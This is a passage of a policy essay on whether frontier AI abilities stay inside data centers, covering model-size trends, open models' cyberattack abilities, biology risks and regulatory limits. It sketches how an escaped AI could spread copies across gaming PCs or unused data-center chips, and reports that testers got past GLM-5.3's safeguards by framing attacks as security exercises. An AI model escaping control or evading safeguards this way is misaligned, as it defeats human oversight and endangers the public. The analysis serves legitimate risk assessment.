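The forecast nearly came true on the Intelligence Index within two months. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and in August Qwen3.8 27B scored one point less with about a 28th of the parameters. But Osman's standard also includes useful work as an agent, which one index isn't enough to judge. The small model also can't hold as many facts. By the line Li fitted to open models, one with 27 billion parameters should score 47 percent on rare facts and one with 753 billion should score 70 percent. The forecast has probably come true already for someone who wants a coding assistant with web access, but late 2027 still seems early for a small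 model that can do everything GLM-5.2 can.

Osman tends to say that small models have caught up before broad tests show it. In the same talk, Osman recalled predicting in December 2025 that a workstation card would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, and said this had happened by March 2026. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0 on the ECI, and no open model of any size scored that high until April, when GLM-5.1 did. GLM-5.1 has far too many parameters to run on one such card. Osman also said that Qwen3.6 27B beat Qwen3.5-397B, a model almost 15 times its size and two to three months older. It did on some coding tests, but the larger model still won several comparisons in knowledge and reasoning.

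### Three trajectories

The size gap and the lag can each widen or narrow in the future. The dates in the table are based on the frontier in mid-2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI, and the frontier in mid-2028.

| Trajectory | Lag on a gaming card | Mid-2026 ability arrives | Mid-2028 ability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size gap widens, lag stays constant | 6 to 12 months | by mid-2027 | by mid-2029 |
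| Both widen | 18 months, then 26 | December 2027 | September 2030 |
| Both narrow | falls to 6 months or less | early 2027 | by the end of 2028 |

The size gap widens if frontier models grow by a factor of 1.7 a year, the middle rate from the section on future model sizes, while the memory of gaming cards grows 10 percent a year. By mid-2030, a frontier model would then need 12.4 TB, and a top card would have 41 GB available for a model. The frontier model would need about 300 times the memory available on the card, up from 56 times, so closing the gap would take 8.2 halvings in model size instead of 5.8. For the lag to stay constant, small models would have to improve about 40 percent faster than now, or the extra parameters of frontier models would have to add little ability. The clearest sign of a constant lag would be a model that fits on a 32 GB card and scores at least 162 on the ECI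 by mid-2027.

If the halving time stays at 3.3 months while the size gap grows this way, the formula's lag rises from 18 months to 26. The table's dates for this trajectory are based on test scores instead. Since late 2024 the frontier has gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 10.5 for small models up to April 2026. If both rates continue, the lag grows by three months for every year that small models advance. Signs of this trajectory would include a longer lag on private tests, larger frontier models with clearly better scores, and strong models that their developers keep internal, so that nobody else can learn from them.

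In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 174 on Epoch's index, according to Globaia. Epoch's trend line had projected about 168 for that month, with 174 at the upper end of its 90 percent range. Small models hardly improved in the meantime. Nanbeige4.3-33B leads them on the Progress Index with 306 points, three more than Qwen3.8 27B from August.

Both can narrow only if frontier models grow by less than 10 percent a year, or if cards gain memory much faster than they have. Even 15 percent annual growth in frontier models would widen the size gap slightly. Frontier models shrank in 2023 and 2024, and K3.1 Pro is no larger than K3. But data centers already have room for larger models, and memory prices seem unlikely to fall much before 2028. Signs that both are narrowing would be a gaming card with 48 GB or more at an ordinary price, a new generation of frontier models with fewer parameters,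 and small models that match the frontier on private tests within six months.

The evidence that the size gap will widen through 2030 is fairly strong, and I put the probability at perhaps 85 percent. The evidence about the lag is much weaker. Up to April 2026, ECI scores suggest that the lag is growing, as do private tests of open models in general. But if Qwen3.8 27B would score between 152 and 156 on the ECI, small models have gained 12.5 to 15 points a year since Phi-4, about as fast as the frontier. A wider size gap with a constant lag therefore seems slightly more likely (roughly 45 percent) than a wider gap with a longer lag (roughly 40 percent). There is about a 10 percent chance that both shrink, and a 5 percent chance that the size gap narrows while the lag grows.

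## What this means for keeping dangerous capability inside data centers

The strongest AI systems will probably still need data-center hardware in 2030. That does not keep any particular dangerous ability inside data centers, because open-weight and smaller models reach it later. In 2026, an open-weight model took less than five months to come close to the best closed model at building cyberattacks. It is far too big for a gaming GPU, but it runs on a server that almost anyone can rent.

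### Misuse and dispersed copies

People worry about two things when powerful AI can run outside data centers. One is misuse, in which someone runs a model on their own hardware to prepare an attack, and no company can refuse the request or close the account. The other is an AI system that escapes its developer's control and runs as many copies on scattered machines, so that shutting down one facility doesn't stop it.

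Against misuse, a large size gap keeps people from running the frontier model itself on a laptop. They have to use the developer's service instead, where the developer can monitor requests, ban users and improve the safeguards. Developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

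The size gap does not keep people from running a smaller model with the same ability on their own devices, and it offers little protection against theft. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 TB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. The thief would then need a couple of servers to run the copy, which a government or a large criminal group can afford.

The size gap helps more against dispersed copies. An escaped model of K3's size could not run in the memory of a single gaming PC. It could divide its layers among 56 PCs, each with an RTX 5090, and pass every token through all of them in turn. If each step over home internet connections took 50 milliseconds, one token would take 2.8 seconds and 100,000 tokens would take more than three days. The chain would also break whenever an owner turned off a PC, unless it had spares. If frontier models grow at the middle rate,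 one from 2030 would need about 300 such PCs and 15 seconds per token, or 17 days for the same 100,000 tokens. (A chain like this can work on many texts at once, so its total output could still be large.)

But an escaped system would have better places to run than home PCs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI data centers were running the equivalent of about 16 million NVIDIA H100 chips at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of it. One percent of the rest would be at least 80,000 chips. If those were H200s, they could hold 5,000 copies of K3 running at full speed, at 16 chips each, compared with about 500 slow copies on one percent of the RTX 5090s in use.

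A smaller model could spread across gaming PCs, running at full speed with one copy per graphics card. Its general ability would roughly match that of frontier models a year earlier. It is unclear whether that would be enough for it to survive on other people's machines against defenders who have better models.

### Why a constant lag only delays misuse

The skill needed to break into a badly protected water utility doesn't increase when better AI models are developed. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. Frontier targets concern the best systems at any given time, while fixed-capability targets concern one level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the power grid. Rules for huge computing clusters can cover the best systems for as long as those systems need such clusters. But a fixed level of ability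 takes less computing power every year, so rules aimed at it would eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

Lyptus Research measures AI models' cyber ability by how long the hardest tasks they can complete would take a human, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models of early 2026 managed tasks that would take a human about three hours, and this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail by the same 5.7 months, so they manage tasks about half as long.

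If both trends continue, open models will stay at half the frontier's level, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Within a year, the frontier would go from 3 hours to about 13, and open models from 1.5 hours to 6.5. If a defender is safe only while attackers' models can't complete a three-hour task, the lag provides 5.7 months of safety.

A growing lag, too, only delays the danger. If the size gap and the lag both widen, the general ability of mid-2026 frontier models reaches a gaming card in December 2027, compared with mid-2027 or earlier if the lag stays constant. Limited device memory could permanently keep an ability off consumer devices only if the ability required something that small models can't hold, such as a large store of rare facts.

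Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why access spreads while the largest developers stay ahead. They write the performance $p$ of a model as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on training, $f_h$ converts money into arithmetic operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve $f_h$, and better training methods improve $f_a$.

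By Pilz and colleagues' figures, the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the number needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year, so training that costs $100 million would cost about $2 million three years later. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more people can afford the same performance. The same progress also lets a developer who still spends $100 million train a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

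Their model is about the cost of training, but memory works similarly. Better training data lets a developer fit a given ability into a smaller model and also improves the largest models. Large developers therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and others get them later. Large developers have also increased their spending much faster than anyone else, which widens their lead but doesn't stop those abilities from spreading.

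A lead in capability matters less where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement makes little difference. If a kind of attack has a similar limit, an attacker with last year's model can do about as much damage as one with this year's.

Defenders can raise the level of ability needed for an attack. If software becomes harder to break as fast as attackers' models improve, those models never become able to break it. So the months between the release of a frontier model and the arrival of equally capable models on other hardware are only useful if defenders use them to strengthen defenses.

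### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls these months an adaptation buffer. The frontier model shows what attackers will soon be able to do, and society can use the months before they can do it to prepare. Preparing for cyberattacks could mean training the operators of power grids and hospitals, building defensive software with the best models, and planning for recovery. Preparing for biological threats could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease outbreaks, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats such preparation as necessary alongside limits on the models themselves.

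Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back the weights of new frontier models, which delays the spread of dangerous abilities. Better tests can also lengthen it by showing earlier that such an ability is coming. Toner supports both but opposes trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. With nuclear weapons, governments could concentrate on enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also says that this physical bottleneck made nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable, though at enormous cost. Toner compares controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

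In 2026, cyber defenders had several months to use a model with advanced attack capabilities before the weights of a similar one were released. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, in mid-August and released its weights about two weeks later.

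Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities is much easier than installing the fixes on every computer that needs them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, notes that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can. The time defenders have before open models catch up may also be shrinking. AISI found that open models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, while those released in spring 2026 were only 4 to 7 months behind.

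A buffer can also end early if someone finds a way to get better performance from a model that is already public. In Lyptus Research's tests, the length of tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. If open models gain as much from longer runs, a model that looked safe at release may not stay safe.

Toner admits that the strategy might fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. It also isn't meant for AI systems that act against human wishes. People have long adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Keeping a frontier system in known facilities therefore matters more when the concern is dispersed copies acting against human wishes than when it is misuse.

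### Cyberattacks: what open models can do

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones in cyber ability and found similar gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October, reports that GLM-5.3 scores the same on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. These results are for the best open models of any size, not for models that fit on a gaming card.

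The gap was smaller for the narrower skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Mythos Preview did not yet exist in January or February, six to seven months before GLM-5.3. Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended, and that it more than doubled its predecessor's score on one benchmark.

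In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) at Epoch AI then tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the fix appears in the public source code before users receive the update. An attacker who understands the fix can infer the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated yet. The test gave the model up to 48 hours per Firefox version and only the information available when that version came out.

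The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each time, the model produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Against the most recent versions, it had to combine a flaw revealed by a fix with an unpublished one. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw, and Firefox's makers fixed it on October 27.

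The $1,000 doesn't include setting up the experiment. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, much of it on preliminary tests and on building a realistic offline copy of the environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never broke in, so defenses still matter. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Closed models could do this a few months earlier. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and another 8 from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code isn't public. Early access helped defenders find flaws, but it can also help attackers later, because every published fix points to a flaw. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but the attacks took less than two days to build.

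### What hardware GLM-5.3 needs

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with 700 billion parameters. (The count given earlier for GLM-5.2 is closer to 750 billion.) At 4.25 bits per weight that takes about 400 GB, or 14 times what an RTX 5090 can spare. It fits on a server with eight H100s. It would also fit on the 512 GB Mac Studio that Apple no longer sells, though it would run much more slowly there.

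A gaming PC could keep the experts on its drive, but that would be too slow for this attack. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens of a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.3 costs about the same, $1,000 pays for about 2 billion tokens, most of them probably text that the model reads rather than writes. In PagedMoE's fastest setting, the PC in Lin and colleagues' tests generated 2.6 tokens per second with GLM-5.2. If the model writes only 1 percent of the 2 billion tokens, or 20 million, the writing alone would take about three months at that speed, and Firefox users would receive a dozen updates in that time.

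For this attack, the size gap still protects against people who have only a gaming PC, but the protection is temporary. As with GLM-5.2, the memory needed would have to halve 3.8 times for a model as good as GLM-5.3 to fit on a gaming card. With halving times of 3.3 to 7 months, that would happen between about September 2027 and November 2028. It could happen sooner, because Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 on a general index within two months. But a high general score doesn't guarantee that a small model can keep working on one attack for two days.

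### Is there evidence of harm?

By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed this out and sees it as an argument against banning open models. This is weak evidence, because investigators often need months to reconstruct an attack and may never learn which model the attackers used. Open models do play a part in real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

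Open models help defenders as well. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. A small company with no access to restricted models can use an open one to check its own software, and a ban would remove that benefit.

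### Biology: rare facts and missing tests

Small models store few rare facts, and biology has many of them. A general model on a phone probably contains much less information than a frontier model about unusual organisms or why laboratory work fails. That should make it less useful to someone trying to do harm.

How much a small model's shortage of facts worsens its performance depends on how far it can compensate by looking things up. If it searches documents stored on the device, no company has a record of the search. But retrieval helps less with problems that an expert recognizes from experience, and a beginner in a laboratory would have many of those. So the shortage probably weakens small models most at giving the practical help a novice would most need. This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

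The available evaluations concern frontier models. In a safety report quoted by Toner, OpenAI wrote that the models behind Deep Research, a research tool from early 2025, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By spring 2026, a model that fits on a gaming card had matched the general test scores of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. If biological ability tracked those scores, models on gaming cards would already be at about the level OpenAI described. If it depends on knowing rare facts, they are still far from it. There seem to be no published biology evaluations of models this small that could settle the question. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

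The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models on local hardware, such as DeepSeek, have already made it impossible to detect this kind of misuse or enforce safeguards. DeepSeek's full-size models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, though, so "local" here means a private server. The paper is right that nobody monitors such a server, but it doesn't show how much the models would help with such misuse.

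Some specialized biology models are small because they don't need a broad memory of facts. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help design biological weapons. The gap between the memory that frontier models need and the memory that consumer devices have does not keep such tools inside data centers.

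Biology may also favor the attacker, since even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for something designed with a weaker one. However, a biological attack requires materials and laboratory equipment that a cyberattack does not, and companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders whatever computer the customer uses.

### Rented servers instead of laptops

At first, dangerous abilities leave the leading companies' control mainly through open models running on servers, rather than on consumer devices. Open models on servers matched the frontier's cyber abilities after 4 to 7 months, while Epoch AI put the general lag for models that fit on a gaming card at 6 to 12 months. The gaming-card lag is probably longer for work that small models weren't tuned for. Until models that fit on a gaming card catch up, anyone who can get a server can run the open model.

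Servers are easy to rent. At $3 per chip-hour, a server with eight H200s costs $24 an hour, and it can hold GLM-5.3 at 8 bits per weight. Kimi K3, which is better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks according to CAISI, needs two of these servers. By May 2026, rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, but even if the $24 rate rose by 30 percent, $1,000 would pay for 32 hours on one server. Renting a server for a single attack is much cheaper than buying a good gaming PC.

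The difference is who could notice:

| Where the open model runs | Who could intervene | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company's service | The hosting company | The customer's account and every prompt |
| Rented chips | The cloud provider | The customer's account, the payment and the amount of hardware, but normally not the prompts |
| A privately owned server | The seller, when selling it | The buyer |
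| A gaming PC or phone | Practically nobody | |

Hosting companies have so far done little to stop misuse of the models they host. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through these companies, told it that the task was a security exercise and otherwise behaved like real attackers. No provider's safeguards stopped them, not even Z.ai's own. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Better monitoring by hosting companies would probably stop careless attackers, but skilled ones would rent chips and run the model themselves.

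The decision to release the weights comes first, and nobody can reverse it. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety checks and security work, but defenders need months. The White House's voluntary framework, under which the government reviews some closed models for cyber risks, reportedly did not cover open models as of August.

Overseeing only the leading developers would miss most of the world's servers, since the top five used less than half of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. The leaders' share may grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the total and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. After five years, they would have more than 80 percent. Everyone else's share would shrink to about 16 percent, but the world's total would be 243 times as large, so everyone else would have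 almost 50 times as much computing power as today and could run a model like GLM-5.3 more easily than ever.

### What limits could cover on each trajectory

Governments could use three kinds of limits based on data centers. Compute thresholds put extra duties on developers whose models take more than a certain number of operations to train. Customer checks require cloud providers to verify who rents large amounts of hardware. Chip tracking records where advanced chips are.

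| Trajectory | Compute thresholds | Customer checks | Chip tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size gap widens, lag stays constant | Catch new frontier models if the threshold keeps rising | Cover misuse of open models on rented servers for up to about eight months before small models catch up | Covers the clusters behind frontier models |
| Both widen | The same | Cover it for about one to two years | The same, and private servers matter for longer |
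| Both narrow | Miss more and more capable models | Soon lose their effect, as models move to PCs | Would have to include gaming cards |

Compute thresholds are best suited to regulating frontier models. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528. Regulators would have to either supervise hundreds of models or raise the threshold and stop covering abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

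A training-compute threshold also misses progress that needs little new compute. GLM-5.3 became much better at attacks than GLM-5.2 through further training of the same base model. Small models can stay below the threshold. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold.

Chip tracking is also better suited to large clusters than to small servers. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, enough for at most 200 clusters of 100,000 chips or 2.5 million servers with eight chips each. Inspectors could visit 200 sites. Toner says export controls are likewise useless for preventing someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a frontier cluster.

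If frontier models keep outgrowing the memory of consumer devices, but their capabilities still reach those devices after the same delay, data-center limits would give regulators advance warning of dangerous capabilities and only slightly slow their spread. Most of the protection would have to come from defenses that are ready within months.

Customer checks are most valuable if the size gap and the lag both grow, because open models would then need servers for a year or two before small models caught up. But a longer lag on gaming cards doesn't protect against people who can rent a server without being checked. If both grow, governments would therefore gain the most from cooperation among cloud providers in different countries, since a customer turned away by one provider could otherwise go to another.

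If both gaps narrow, limits on data centers would cover less than in any other case. A stolen frontier model might run on an expensive desktop, so protecting the weights would matter more. Rules strict enough to keep a given ability off PCs would have to apply to millions of private owners. Toner's objection that such a regime would be invasive and ineffective would be strongest in this case, and society would have to rely on physical bottlenecks and better defenses. Dispersed copies would also become a much more serious problem, because the strongest systems could run unnoticed on ordinary machines.

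### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

On the optimistic reading, the location of the strongest systems matters most. They will probably need racks of linked chips with large power supplies, which are hard to hide. Governments can find these facilities, inspect them and, if necessary, shut them down. Defenders can use the strongest models before attackers get anything comparable, as they did with Mythos Preview. Some dangers also require a system that is ahead of all others. For example, a system that only matches last year's frontier is unlikely to outwit the best defenders.

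On a pessimistic reading, older frontier models are enough for serious harm. Attackers don't need the best model to target hospitals with old software, and those hospitals are slow to improve their security. A lead of several months then only delays when harm can start. Each new frontier model also adds to the abilities that will later become widely available.

The optimistic reading is more convincing for AI systems that escape human control, as long as the size gap stays large and someone monitors rented servers as well as the leading companies. The pessimistic reading has better support for cyber misuse, even though the serious attacks it predicts have not clearly appeared yet. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's abilities too dangerous for general release, and by the end of August anyone could download a model with similar abilities. For biology, the evidence is too thin to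 favor either reading. Testing models that fit on a gaming card would be a cheap way to improve that evidence.
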